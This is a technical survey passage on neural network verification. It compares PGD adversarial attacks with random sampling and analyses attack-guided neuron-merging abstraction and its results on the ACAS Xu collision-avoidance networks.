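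PGD did much better on other networks in the same study. On an MNIST network trained against Euclidean attacks, PGD with 10,000 restarts was slightly stronger than the new attack at the three largest radii. On two CIFAR-10 networks with 2.9 million units each, the results of the two attacks stayed within 3 percentage points of each other. All these figures use Euclidean distance, so they are only indirect evidence about the box-shaped input sets that most verifiers use.

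Two other papers also found stronger attacks. *Enhancing Gradient-based Attacks with Symbolic Intervals* (2019) combined gradients with sound bounds on the network's outputs. Using 100,000 random starts, as Mądry and colleagues had, it showed that PGD is not the strongest possible gradient attack, contrary to their conclusion. On three adversarially trained MNIST networks, its attack achieved an average relative improvement of 47% over PGD. *On Robustness to Adversarial Examples and Polynomial Optimization* (2019) used semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation, to attack two-layer ReLU networks and found adversarial examples for 30% of the images on which PGD had failed.

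Stronger attacks still find adversarial inputs that PGD misses on recent networks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) tested a CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 8/255. The network's accuracy was 79.8% on clean images, 51.3% under PGD with 50 steps, and 42.4% under AutoAttack, so PGD missed at least 24% of the correctly classified images that AutoAttack could break. The network was trained with a fast single-step attack, which can make a network look more robust than it is.

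### Counterexamples hidden on purpose

In the benchmark by Zhou and colleagues, attacks missed 206 of 260 planted counterexamples. Its construction is close to the one the 2017 paper warned about. Every coordinate of a planted point is at least 98% of the way from the centre of the box to its edge, so the point lies near a corner. The training loss has two parts. The first makes the network misclassify the planted point, but has no effect once the wrong class leads by 0.01, because larger leads made the points easier for attacks to find. The second trains the network to correctly classify the points produced by PGD, which runs with up to 150 restarts of 150 steps. It includes points from the last 300 rounds of training, because training on only the newest ones tended to undo earlier fixes.

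The method worked better on some networks than on others. All 20 planted points stayed hidden on the two vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On convolutional networks with average pooling, 19 of 20 stayed hidden in boxes of radius 0.5, but only 1 of 20 did in boxes of radius 0.2.

Complete verifiers, with 100 seconds per query, also found few of the hidden points. For three of the nine architectures, no verifier found any. One exception was α,β-CROWN on the two networks with sigmoid activations. It found an average of 65% when it divided the input box into smaller boxes, but none when it split on the activations. One of those networks had only a single hidden counterexample, so the average is not very reliable. A plausible reason for the difference is that the tool attacks again inside each smaller box, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*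 (2026) describes. Counterexamples may be easier to find there, because a basin that fills a millionth of the original box can fill a large part of a smaller one.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) included a version of this benchmark in which every query had a counterexample, so any claimed proof probably indicated a bug. The 2026 competition used 60 queries on two networks.

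### What recent competition results add

In the 2026 competition, the PGD search in SuperSimple found 85% as many violations as α,β-CROWN. Ladner and colleagues count SuperSimple as taking part in 17 benchmarks and α,β-CROWN in 24, so some of the gap comes from networks that SuperSimple did not handle. The remaining 15% therefore doesn't measure how often PGD misses a violation. The choice of queries also affects the figure. For the vision transformer benchmark, for example, the designers removed every image on which PGD with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps found a counterexample, which excluded the violations that PGD finds most easily.

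The same report allows a rough comparison of PGD with sampling, because one research group entered both NNV, which starts with sampling, and its successor n2v, which uses PGD. NNV found 963 violations and n2v found 1,045. But n2v took part in 21 benchmarks and NNV in 19, and NNV can also find counterexamples by exact analysis after sampling fails. n2v's higher count fits the linear argument, but it is weak evidence because the difference is small and has many possible causes.

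Proofs of robustness limit how many violations an attack can have missed. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) notes, a network's accuracy under attack is never below its certified accuracy, the share of images for which a verifier proves robustness. Any missed violations must be among the images that the attack could not break and the verifier could not prove robust. In a test of 60,000 queries on six networks trained to be easy to verify, α,β-CROWN left 5.0% unresolved after 1,000 seconds each, ranging from 1.3% to 14.3% across the networks. The whole tool, including its search through smaller regions, could have missed violations only in these unresolved queries, but PGD alone could have missed more.

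These studies show that PGD is imperfect, but none compares it with plain random sampling on the same budget, so they don't show that random points would be better. A missed violation also matters less for an indicator set than for a final verdict, since a run that stops just short of a violation on the original network may still reveal that an abstraction is too coarse.

Some methods need a point that violates the simplified model. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) rejects PGD because a failed attack returns a point that satisfies the property. Instead, it takes the input that minimises the linear lower bound the verifier has already computed. Over a box, this input is the corner reached by a sign step from the centre against the bound's weights. The calculation for linear functions therefore applies exactly,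 and the verifier gets the point without extra computation.

### Extremes and volumes

Attack points are a poor choice for estimating a volume or an average. In the toy network, z₂ is 11 or more on only 1/120 of the box, but every PGD run on z₂ ends in this region, so an estimate based on the final points would put the region's share of the box at 100%. A thousand uniform samples would include about eight points from the region, which gives an estimate close to the true 0.8%.

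Preimage approximation is a verification method that depends on such estimates. The preimage of a property is the set of all inputs whose outputs satisfy it. Verifiers usually ask whether this set includes the whole input region, but it can also be useful to know how much of the region it covers. Björklund, Zaitsev and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, improve an algorithm called PREMAP, which builds an approximation from inside the preimage:

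1. Compute linear lower bounds on the output requirements over the region. The inputs for which these bounds already satisfy the property form a polytope, a shape with flat sides, that lies entirely within the preimage.
2. Use samples to estimate how much of the preimage the polytopes found so far cover. Stop if the share has reached a target, such as 90%.
3. Otherwise, choose the part of the region with the largest uncovered volume and split it in two according to whether one ReLU is on or off. Repeat the first step for both parts.

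PREMAP estimates how much of a part's volume lies inside a shape by multiplying the part's volume by the fraction of its samples that fall inside the shape. This works only if the samples are uniform. The original version drew one large set of samples at the start and divided it at every split, so the number of samples per part fell quickly. Ten rounds of even splits would reduce 1,000 samples to about one per part.

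The new version draws more samples when a part has too few. It first uses rejection sampling, which draws points uniformly from a box and discards those outside the part. As the parts shrink, this discards almost every point, so the algorithm switches to hit-and-run sampling. This method starts from a known point inside a polytope that encloses the part, picks a random direction, finds where the line through the point in that direction leaves the polytope, and moves to a uniformly chosen point on the segment inside. Successive points are correlated, so the algorithm takes several steps before recording one. The polytope can be larger than the part, so the algorithm also discards points where the ReLUs are not in the required states.

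Björklund and colleagues tested both versions on images of traffic signs in which a small square patch could take any colours. For a convolutional network, excluding the easiest cases, the new version reached 90% coverage within ten minutes in 185 of 342 cases, and the old one in 54. It is unclear how much the new sampling contributed, because the new version also has tighter bounds and a better rule for choosing which ReLU to split, and the ablation study tests only those two changes.

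The samples can't put a wrong input into the approximation, because the linear bounds guarantee every polytope. But a bad sample can make the estimated coverage too high, so the algorithm stops too early. When all the samples fall on one side of a split, Björklund and colleagues allow the algorithm to skip the empty side, since its volume is probably too small to affect the coverage much. A verifier looking for violations could not safely skip that side, because a single counterexample there would disprove the property.

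## How does attack-guided abstraction decide when to stop merging neurons?

Attack-guided abstraction merges neurons one pair at a time and stops when PGD finds an input on which the merged network violates the property. One such input is enough, so the clustering of attack points at the extremes is not a problem here, although it would make an estimate of volume unreliable.

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz (2019), in *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification*, developed the framework behind the method. It applies counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR), a well-established verification technique, to the structure of a neural network:

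1. Merge neurons to build an abstract network.
2. Run a verifier on the abstract network. If it proves the property, the original query is UNSAT.
3. If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, run the original network on it. If the original also violates the property, the query is SAT.
4. If the counterexample is spurious, split some merged neurons apart until it disappears, and return to the second step.

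The framework assumes that the network has a single output y and that the desired property is y ≤ c. Other properties can be put in this form by adding a few neurons. For example, suppose a violation means that y₂ > y₁ or y₂ > y₃. Two new neurons compute ReLU(y₂ − y₁) and ReLU(y₂ − y₃), and a third adds the results. The sum is positive exactly when a violation occurs, so the desired property becomes that the sum is at most 0.

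With the property in this form, an abstract network is an over-approximation if its output is at least as large as the original's on every allowed input. The merge rule has to guarantee this.

### Splitting neurons into classes

Raising the value of a hidden neuron can raise the output along one path and lower it along another, so a merge could not safely overestimate or underestimate that value. Elboher and colleagues therefore first replace each hidden neuron with copies that each affect the output in only one direction. They give every copy the original's incoming weights and split the outgoing weights among the copies, so the network still computes the same function.

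The algorithm splits each hidden neuron into at most four copies, dividing its outgoing weights by their sign and by their effect on the output. A "pos" copy keeps only positive outgoing weights, and a "neg" copy only negative ones. An "inc" copy raises the output when its value rises, and a "dec" copy lowers it. The algorithm assigns the inc and dec labels layer by layer, starting from the output, because a neuron's effect depends on the labels in the layer after it. With up to four copies each, the 300 hidden neurons of an ACAS Xu network can become 1,200.

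A neuron with outgoing weights of 2 and −1 to two inc neurons and 4 to a dec neuron needs three copies. The weight of 2 goes to a pos-inc copy. The weight of 4 goes to a pos-dec copy, because raising a dec neuron lowers the output. The weight of −1 goes to a neg-dec copy, because lowering an inc neuron also lowers the output.

Liu, Xing and colleagues (2022), in *Abstraction and Refinement*, showed that the inc/dec division is enough by itself. Their tool, NARv, assigns the weights 4 and −1 to the same copy, because raising that copy's value lowers the output through both. The split therefore at most doubles the number of neurons.

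### The merge rule

Two neurons can merge if they are in the same layer and the same class. The new neuron gets its weights as follows:

- From each neuron in the layer before, it takes the larger of the two incoming weights if the pair is inc, and the smaller if the pair is dec.
- To each neuron in the layer after, its outgoing weight is the sum of the two old ones.

Elboher and colleagues leave out biases for simplicity. Liu and colleagues treat them like incoming weights, taking the larger for inc neurons and the smaller for dec neurons. The toy network's merge of h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂ + 2) and h₂ = ReLU(3x₁ − 4x₂) followed this rule. The larger incoming weights are 3 and −2, and the larger bias is 2. The outgoing weights, 3 and 1, add up to 4, so the merge turns 3h₁ + h₂ into 4 · ReLU(3x₁ − 2x₂ + 2).

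To see why the output can't fall, take two pos-inc neurons with values p and q and outgoing weights a and b to some neuron in the next layer. Before the merge, that neuron receives ap + bq from them. The merged neuron takes the larger weight on every incoming connection, so its value t is at least as large as both p and q. The next neuron now receives (a + b)t, which is at least ap + bq because a and b are not negative. Pos-inc neurons connect only to inc neurons, and raising the value of an inc neuron can't lower the output. For dec neurons, the merged value is at most as large as the old ones, and lowering the value of a dec neuron can't lower the output either.

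The argument requires the values from the previous layer to be non-negative. This is always true after a ReLU, but the network's inputs can be negative. If an input is −1, a weight of 4 contributes −4 and a weight of 1 contributes −1, so choosing the larger weight gives the lower value. Elboher and colleagues mention the condition in an example but not in the lemma that justifies the merge. A verifier can satisfy the condition by writing each input as its lower bound plus a non-negative amount and moving the constant part into the biases.

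The order of merges does not affect the result within one layer, but Liu and colleagues show that it can across neighbouring layers. Suppose inc neurons a and b lead to inc neurons c and d, with weights of 1 from a to c and from b to d, and 0 otherwise. Merging c and d first leaves a and b with an outgoing weight of 1 each, and merging a and b then adds these to give 2. If a and b merge first, the merged neuron has a weight of 1 to both c and d, and merging c and d then keeps the larger weight, which is 1. Both networks are sound, but undoing such merges in the wrong order may not leave an over-approximation. NARv therefore records which merges depend on which others.

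### Which pair to merge, and when to stop

Each merge removes one neuron, so Elboher and colleagues choose the pair whose merger should reduce accuracy the least. For every allowed pair, they find the largest difference between corresponding incoming weights, then merge the pair with the smallest result. In one of their examples, three neurons have incoming weights (1, −2), (4, −1) and (2, −3). The largest difference is 3 for the first and second neurons, 2 for the second and third, and 1 for the first and third, so the first and third merge. This rule needs no sample inputs, unlike the clustering method of Ashok and colleagues.

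The simplest approach is abstraction to saturation, which merges pairs of neurons until no allowed pair is left. Each hidden layer then has at most four neurons, one for each class, so an ACAS Xu network with six hidden layers keeps at most 24 hidden neurons. This small network is quick to verify, but its output may be far too high, so the verifier may need many rounds of refinement.

Indicator-guided abstraction is meant to avoid this. After each merge, the algorithm runs the abstract network on the indicator set and stops if any of those inputs violates the property. The user can choose the inputs at random or by a criterion for covering the region. NARv uses the same stopping rule with a sampled set.

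Each merge leaves the output the same or higher at every input, so further merging can never repair a violation, and the margin at an indicator point can never grow. A good indicator point is therefore one where the margin reaches zero after few merges.

In Elboher and colleagues' printed algorithm, the loop returns the network that has just failed the check, so the verifier's first run is certain to find a counterexample unless merging reached saturation without a violation. If the original query is UNSAT, that counterexample is spurious, and the tool must refine the network at least once.

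### The attack-guided algorithm

Zhao and colleagues keep the merge rule and the choice of pairs but replace the fixed indicator set with one that grows. Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Take the original network as the current network.
2. Attack it with PGD and store every point that PGD visits, including the points in the middle of a run. Ten restarts of ten steps give 100 points.
3. If the original network violates the property at a stored point, return the original network. The attack has found a genuine counterexample, so merging has no purpose.
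4. Choose the best pair of neurons and merge it to make a candidate network. If no pair is left, return the current network.
5. Run the candidate on all the stored points. If it violates the property at any of them, discard it and return the current network.
6. Otherwise, attack the candidate itself with PGD. If this finds a violation, discard the candidate and return the current network.
7. If the attack fails, add its points to the stored set, make the candidate the current network, and go back to the fourth step.

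The method checks the old points first because running the network on a stored input takes less computation than computing gradients. The new attack is needed because a merge can move the output's maximum to a different input.

Zhao and colleagues state in a lemma that either the returned network or the network with one more merge has a counterexample. This is true if merging stopped because of a violation, but not if the algorithm ran out of pairs to merge. In that case, the smallest possible network may satisfy the property, and the verifier can finish with a single easy proof.

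The tool, CLEVEREST-NN, also uses PGD to attack the current abstract network before each run of the verifier. If the attack finds a spurious counterexample, the tool refines the network and attacks again. It runs the verifier only when PGD finds no counterexample.

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, also take their indicator set from PGD, but their tool, ARVerifier, attacks only the original network, before any merging. They argue that the resulting points lie closer to the original's decision boundary than random ones. ARVerifier also uses the points to choose pairs. For two neurons in layer i, it computes the similarity score

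2ⁱ × overlap / (value difference × weight difference).

The overlap is the length the two neurons' intervals share, divided by the length they span together. The value difference is the sum of the gaps between the neurons' values over all the PGD points, and the weight difference is the sum of the gaps between their incoming weights. The factor 2ⁱ favours merges in later layers, where an error passes through fewer layers before reaching the output. Because the value difference depends on the PGD points, a different set of points can change which neurons merge as well as when the merging stops.

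### A merge that random samples usually accept

A network with two inputs between 0 and 1 is enough to show why the attack should follow the abstract network. Let

N = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁),

which is the distance between x₁ and x₂. Both hidden neurons are pos-inc, so they can merge. Their incoming weights are (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and the larger of each pair is 1. Their outgoing weights add up to 2. The merged network is

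2 · ReLU(x₁ + x₂).

The original network's highest output is 1, at the corners (1, 0) and (0, 1). The merged network's highest output is 4, at (1, 1), where the original outputs 0.

If the property is "the output is at most 3.9", the original network satisfies it easily, but the merged network violates it wherever x₁ + x₂ is above 1.95. These inputs form a triangle in the corner with two sides of length 0.05, so its area is 0.05²/2, or 0.125% of the square. The probability that a hundred uniform samples all miss it is 0.99875¹⁰⁰, or about 88%.

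PGD on the merged network finds the violation. Both derivatives are positive at every start except (0, 0), so each sign step raises both inputs by 0.25, and clipping stops them at 1. The point reaches (1, 1) in at most four steps. The attack-guided algorithm then discards the merge and returns the original network, which the verifier can prove safe in one run.

An attack on the original network alone would do worse than random sampling. It raises one input and lowers the other, so it moves towards (1, 0) or (0, 1), where the merged network gives only 2. After the first step, x₁ + x₂ is never above 1.75, so only the starting points can land in the triangle. Ten uniform starts all miss it about 99% of the time. The example is an extreme case, because the merge moves the highest point to a corner where the original has its lowest value. In the toy network, however, an attack on either z₂ or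 its merged version would find the right corner.

The advantage over random samples also depends on how badly the merged network fails. With a lower limit on the output, the merged network violates the property on a larger part of the square:

| Highest output allowed | Share of the square with a violation | Chance that 100 uniform samples miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 3.9 | 0.125% | 88% |
| 3.8 | 0.5% | 61% |
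| 3.5 | 3.1% | 4% |
| 3.0 | 12.5% | about 2 in a million |

Random samples are enough to detect an abstraction that is much too coarse. The attack is most useful when the abstraction is only slightly too coarse, because random sampling then becomes much less effective as the number of inputs grows. In the first row, the limit is 2.5% below the merged network's highest output. If the output were a multiple of the sum of five inputs instead of two, the same margin would make the violating corner 0.125⁵/120 of the box, and uniform sampling would need about 3.9 million draws on average to find it.

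Simplifying the network with NARv, which can "freeze" neurons as well as merge them, would avoid the problem. Freezing replaces an inc neuron with an upper bound on its value, or a dec neuron with a lower bound. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a merge raises the output at one input from 5 to 15, but freezing one of the neurons raises it only to 7. In the network above, box propagation shows that each hidden neuron's value is at most 1. Freezing both gives a constant output of 2, which proves the property with no hidden neurons left and no indicator points.

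### Why the points can't make the proof unsound

The points only determine when the algorithm stops merging. Every network in the sequence of merges is an over-approximation, by the argument about p, q and t. If PGD misses a violation, the verifier may later find a spurious counterexample, but the tool checks each counterexample on the original network before it returns SAT.

For the same reason, the proof certificates that Elboher and colleagues proposed in 2025 don't need to record how a tool decided which neurons to merge.

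The guarantee holds whichever points are chosen, but it assumes that the verifier computes correctly. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the verifier Marabou wrongly declared some abstract networks safe. PGD exposed these errors by finding inputs on which the abstract networks violated the property, and Marabou's developers traced the errors to networks with both very large and very small weights.

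### What each merge costs

With ten restarts of ten steps, the algorithm has up to 100k stored points when it tests the k-th merge. It runs the candidate on all of them, and if none violates the property, the new attack needs another 100 evaluations and about as many gradient computations. Over K successful merges, the checks on stored points add up to

100 × K(K + 1)/2

evaluations. For 100 merges this is 505,000, plus 10,000 for the attacks. A fixed set of 100 random points would need only 10,000 in total. Merging an ACAS Xu network from 1,200 hidden neurons down to 24 would take 1,176 merges and about 69 million evaluations, although the algorithm usually has a chance to stop earlier, and repeated points such as corners need only one evaluation.

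Evaluating such small networks is fast compared with proving properties of them. Zhao and colleagues report that the PGD tests in their refinement loop took 0.26 seconds per query on average, while verifying abstract networks without these tests took about 1,007 seconds.

A verifier could also use binary search instead of testing every merge. The rule for choosing pairs uses only the weights, so the sequence of merges is fixed in advance. A point that violates the property after one merge also violates it after every later one. For a fixed set of points, the search would therefore find the last safe merge among 1,176 with about 11 tests. With PGD, the search would be less exact because an attack can fail on a coarse network after succeeding on a finer one.

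### Why stopping early may be a bad choice

An abstract network that passes every test is not necessarily the fastest route to a proof. A simple model shows why. Suppose each refinement makes the next run of the verifier g times as slow, and the run that finally succeeds takes time T. If the tool starts from a much coarser network, all its runs together take less than

T × g/(g − 1).

If g is 2, the total time is less than 2T, so all the failed runs together take less time than the successful one. Starting with a network five refinements larger than necessary would take 32T. But if g is 1.01, a long series of failed runs can take almost 100 times as long as the last run. Starting with a coarse network therefore works well if verification time grows quickly with network size and each refinement removes a lot of error, but poorly if the tool needs many small refinements.

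The algorithm can also stop too soon because it stops at the first violation without trying another pair. The rule for choosing pairs ignores outgoing weights. A pair whose incoming weights differ by 1 merges before a pair whose incoming weights differ by 3, even if the first pair has outgoing weights in the hundreds and the second has outgoing weights near zero. If merging the first pair causes a violation, the algorithm never tries the second, even though merging it would barely have changed the output.

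The initial split enlarges the network, so many merges only undo that growth. An ACAS Xu network with 1,200 hidden neurons after the split needs 900 merges to return to its original size. When Liu and colleagues tested indicator-guided abstraction on these networks, the abstract networks on which it succeeded averaged 860 to 887 hidden neurons, depending on the radius. Even with abstraction to saturation, refinement brought the average back up to between 684 and 828.

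Refinement has an advantage over careful merging because it can respond to an actual failure. Elboher and colleagues use the spurious counterexample to compare each original neuron with the merged neuron that replaced it. They multiply the change in an incoming weight by the change in the neuron's value, and split off the neuron with the largest product. In their example, all three neurons have merged and the counterexample is (1, 0). The products are 9, 0 and 4, so the first neuron separates and the other two stay together. A tool that stops merging early instead leaves separate any neurons it has not yet reached, whether or not they matter to the property.

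Refinement adds time mainly because the verifier normally starts from scratch after each round. Elboher, Cohen and Katz (2022), in *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning*, warn that with poor heuristics, all the rounds together can take longer than verifying the original network directly. They save time by reusing parts of earlier searches. If the verifier has shown that the abstract network has no violation when a merged inc neuron is on, then after that neuron is split in two, the verifier can skip every case in which both new neurons are on. This works because the merged neuron would also be on in those cases, and the abstract network's output would be at least as high.

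Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz expected indicator-guided abstraction to be faster, but on ACAS Xu saturation was almost always faster. They suggest that the coarse networks were so easy to verify that the extra rounds didn't matter. Liu and colleagues later found the opposite on a set of robustness queries for the same networks. Neither experiment used PGD points. An attack gives early stopping a better test of when to stop, but it also helps the refinement loop of CLEVEREST-NN by finding spurious counterexamples without running the verifier, which reduces the computation needed to refine a saturated network.

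## Did attack-guided abstraction speed up verification of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks?

On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, attack-guided abstraction was on average about twice as fast as abstraction to saturation. The experiment can't show that PGD chose better inputs than random sampling would have, because no run used random inputs. A solver fault and a second use of PGD, inside the refinement loop, affected the results.

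### The networks and the queries

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. It chooses one of its 45 networks according to the sensor readings. Each network's five inputs are the distance to the intruder, two angles between the aircraft, and their two speeds. Its five outputs are scores for strong left, weak left, strong right, weak right and clear of conflict, which means the aircraft can safely stay on course. ACAS Xu selects the option with the lowest score.

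Elboher and colleagues prepared two sets of queries for these networks, and Zhao and colleagues reused both:

- The 90 clear-of-conflict queries, two per network, concern distant intruders. The network should always advise clear of conflict, so the score for that advice must stay below the score for an alternative, such as the runner-up. All 90 queries are UNSAT, so each one needs a proof.
- The 900 robustness queries, 20 per network, start from sampled points where the best score is far below the second best. Each input can move by up to 0.1, and the query asks whether the second-best advice can overtake the best. Elboher and colleagues expected such queries to be UNSAT for small radii, but Zhao and colleagues found that almost all of these have counterexamples.

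### Saturation against sampled points in 2020

Elboher and colleagues ran their tool, CEGAR-NN, twice on each query, once with saturation and once with indicator-guided abstraction on randomly generated inputs. The time limit was 20 hours. Saturation was almost always faster, as mentioned in the previous section.

The comparison counted only the time that Marabou, the underlying verifier, spent on queries. Leaving out the time for merging and refining may have favoured saturation, because a saturated network needs the most merges and often many splits afterwards. However, Elboher and colleagues report that searching for pairs to merge took negligible time.

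The other results show that a network's size is a poor predictor of verification time. CEGAR-NN with saturation solved 58 of the 90 clear-of-conflict queries, while Marabou alone solved 35. On the queries that both solved, the median time was 1,045 seconds with CEGAR-NN and 63,671 seconds with Marabou alone. Yet the abstract networks on which CEGAR-NN succeeded averaged 385 neurons, counting inputs and outputs, compared with 310 in an original network. Elboher and colleagues think these larger networks were easier to verify because many of the original neurons were still merged.

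### Attacking each abstract network before verifying it

CLEVEREST-NN also uses PGD after building the first abstract network. Its CEGAR loop attacks each abstract network and runs Marabou only when the attack finds no violation. If the attack finds an input that also violates the property on the original network, CLEVEREST-NN returns SAT without running Marabou. Early abstract networks are usually coarse, so an attack can often find a violation much faster than a verifier can.

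This loop works with either method of building the first abstract network, so Zhao and colleagues tested each method with and without the attack in the loop. Each query had a three-hour limit on a CPU, and each attack used 10 restarts of 10 steps.

### Results on the clear-of-conflict queries

| First abstract network | PGD before each verifier run | Solved, out of 90 | Verifier runs per query |
|---|---|---|---|
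| Saturation | No | 41 | 2.24 |
| Attack-guided | No | 55 | 2.49 |
| Saturation | Yes | 61 | 1.09 |
| Attack-guided | Yes | 62 | 1.00 |

Without PGD in the loop, attack-guided abstraction solved 14 more queries than saturation. It was faster on 75.68% of the queries that both solved, with an average speed-up of 2.23 times. The percentage implies an overlap of 37 queries, so attack-guided abstraction alone solved 18 and saturation alone solved 4.

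With PGD in the loop, attack-guided abstraction and saturation solved almost the same number of queries. Attack-guided abstraction was faster on 77% of the shared queries, with an average speed-up of 2.17 times, and it solved more queries at time limits up to 5,500 seconds. Zhao and colleagues describe saturation as slightly better beyond that point, although attack-guided abstraction had solved one more query at three hours.

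Adding the attack to the loop raised the total by 20 for saturation but by only 7 for attack-guided abstraction. The two uses of PGD overlap because both detect abstract networks that are too coarse. If the tool merges too far at the start, the loop can correct this quickly because its attacks take little time.

The number of verifier runs shows how well the attacks worked. Every query here needs at least one run because only Marabou can prove UNSAT. The full version of CLEVEREST-NN never needed more than one, so Marabou never returned a spurious counterexample that PGD had missed. PGD did much worse on the MNIST networks discussed earlier. The ACAS Xu networks may be easier to attack because they have far fewer inputs and because a coarse abstract network may violate the property over a large region.

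Without the attack in the loop, attack-guided abstraction needed slightly more verifier runs than saturation, even though it started from a less coarse network. Zhao and colleagues explain that a saturated network often needs many changes before a counterexample disappears, so one round of refinement can make it much more exact. An attack-guided network needs only a few changes per round, so the next network may still be slightly too coarse. Despite the extra runs, the shorter rounds saved time overall. The averages leave out the queries on which Marabou gave wrong answers.

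The average of 2.49 verifier runs per query is hard to reconcile with the printed algorithm, which returns the last network that passed the PGD check. If the code did this, Marabou would have found about 1.5 spurious counterexamples per query that PGD had missed, yet a new attack with the same settings would have found all of them in the loop. More probably, the code returned the network after one further merge, as the indicator-guided algorithm does. The first verifier run would then always fail, so every query would need at least two runs.

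### How large was the speed-up?

The full version of CLEVEREST-NN solved 62 queries, compared with 41 for CEGAR-NN with saturation. Its average speed-up on shared queries was 3.75 times, but the mean time on those queries fell by a factor of only 1.73, from 3,584 seconds to 2,076. The larger figure is probably the mean of the speed-ups on individual queries, which a few very large values can dominate.

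The mean running times support this reading. Attacks took 0.26 seconds on average and verifier runs took 1,007 seconds, so attacks were about 3,900 times faster, but Zhao and colleagues report an average speed-up of 31,513 times. If they calculated the figures of 2.23 and 2.17 in the same way, attack-guided abstraction may have saved less than half of the total time.

It is also unclear what saved time when both methods used the attack in the loop. Both ran Marabou about once per query in that setting, so the difference must come from merging and refining, or from how hard the final network was to verify. Zhao and colleagues attribute the improvement without the attack in the loop to fewer merge operations, but they do not report separate times for these steps.

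### How a solver fault affected the comparison

Saturation without the attack loop failed on 28 of the 90 queries because Marabou wrongly declared an abstract network safe, the solver fault described in the previous section. The original queries are all UNSAT, so the final answer would still have been right, but the proof was invalid. Zhao and colleagues checked the abstract networks with another complete verifier and counted these cases as errors.

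Saturation makes the fault more likely because each merge adds the outgoing weights of two neurons, which can produce very large weights that help trigger it. Attack-guided abstraction avoided the errors by rejecting a network as soon as PGD found a violation, and the loop avoided them by refining the network before Marabou ran on it.

Solver errors make it hard to compare the 55 queries solved by attack-guided abstraction with the 41 solved by saturation. Saturation failed on 49 queries, 28 because of solver errors and 21 because it ran out of time. With a correct solver, it could have solved anywhere from 41 to 69 queries, which may be more or fewer than the 55 solved by attack-guided abstraction.

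The results with the loop suggest that the solver fault explains much of the gap. Adding PGD to saturation raised the number of solved queries from 41 to 61, but the average speed-up on the 41 queries solved both ways was only 1.09 times. That speed-up is probably too small to have solved many of the 21 queries that had timed out, so most of the 20 extra queries probably came from the 28 with solver errors. PGD does help by avoiding these errors, but that benefit would disappear if the solver were fixed.

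The average speed-up of 2.23 times is more reliable in this respect because it covers only queries that both methods solved correctly. The fault could also have affected the 2020 experiment, which used the same solver and the same kind of abstraction. If it did, some of the quick proofs that made saturation look better were invalid, and this could not have been detected from the final answers to the clear-of-conflict queries.

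### Results on the robustness queries

On the 900 robustness queries, Zhao and colleagues compared only the two versions with attack-guided abstraction. The version with PGD in the loop solved 877 queries, and the version without it solved 860. The version with PGD in the loop was faster on every query that both solved, by an average of 29.52 times.

These figures provide little evidence about how to choose inputs for merging. Almost all of the queries have real counterexamples, and the loop usually found one without running Marabou. A single attack on the original network, before any abstraction, would have had much the same effect.

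The version without the loop already ran such an attack as the first step of attack-guided abstraction. But the printed algorithm discards the counterexample and keeps only the unmerged network, so Marabou must find a violation again in a network that the initial split made larger. If the code followed the printed algorithm, much of the 29.52-fold speed-up came from avoiding this repeated work.

Abstraction itself had mixed results on these queries. In the earlier experiment by Elboher and colleagues, Marabou alone solved 893 of the 900 within 20 hours, while CEGAR-NN with saturation solved 805. On the 805 queries that both solved, CEGAR-NN took a median of 0.026 seconds, compared with 15.07 for Marabou. CLEVEREST-NN solved 877, also fewer than Marabou, but it had a much shorter time limit.

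Zhao and colleagues also used the two attack-guided versions to estimate the largest radius at which a network is robust. They ran 20 binary searches on one ACAS Xu network, allowing six hours for each. Each step is a complete verification query that halves the range in which the largest radius can lie. The version with PGD in the loop completed 3.35 steps on average, compared with 1.2 for the version without it. An attack helps because a real counterexample exists within any radius that is too large.

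### Would random inputs have worked as well?

Zhao and colleagues left indicator-guided abstraction out of their experiment because Elboher and colleagues had found it much worse than saturation. They therefore compared attack-guided abstraction, which uses PGD inputs, with saturation, which uses none. Attack-guided abstraction also stops merging earlier than saturation, so the experiment measures the combined effect of stopping early and using PGD to decide when.

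Liu and colleagues later reran CEGAR-NN, and their results suggest that early stopping can help without PGD. They tested both of the tool's original methods on robustness queries for the ACAS Xu networks, with 900 queries at each radius and a one-hour limit. The indicator-guided method used inputs sampled before merging began.

| Radius | Solved with sampled inputs | Solved with saturation | Mean time with sampled inputs | Mean time with saturation |
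|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 892 | 884 | 629 s | 1,373 s |
| 0.02 | 815 | 731 | 1,185 s | 1,980 s |
| 0.03 | 497 | 368 | 2,331 s | 2,836 s |
| 0.04 | 327 | 233 | 2,742 s | 3,035 s |

Verification was faster with sampled inputs than with saturation at every radius, which contradicts the reason for leaving sampled inputs out. At a radius of 0.01, the mean time with saturation was 2.2 times as long. Zhao and colleagues found a similar 2.23-fold speed-up with PGD, but the two figures come from different queries and probably from different kinds of average. Still, random inputs might have given most or all of the benefit.

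Several differences could explain why this result disagrees with the 2020 one. The time limit was much shorter, and the radii were smaller than the 0.1 that Elboher and colleagues used for robustness. The 2020 comparison also counted only Marabou's running time.

A fair test on the 90 clear-of-conflict queries would replace each set of 100 PGD points with 100 uniform samples and keep the merge rule, solver and refinement loop the same. Random sampling should do relatively well, since gradient steps have only a modest advantage over it when the networks have five inputs.

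### Larger networks and newer tools

*Neuron Similarity-Based Neural Network Verification via Abstraction and Refinement*, the 2025 paper on ARVerifier, directly compares PGD inputs with random ones. The comparison used two MNIST networks, with four and six hidden layers of 256 neurons each, and robustness queries for 25 images at radii of 0.02 and 0.05. Only the method of generating the input set changed, with VeriNet as the verifier throughout. Verification was faster with PGD inputs in most cases, but the paper plots individual times and gives no average speed-up.

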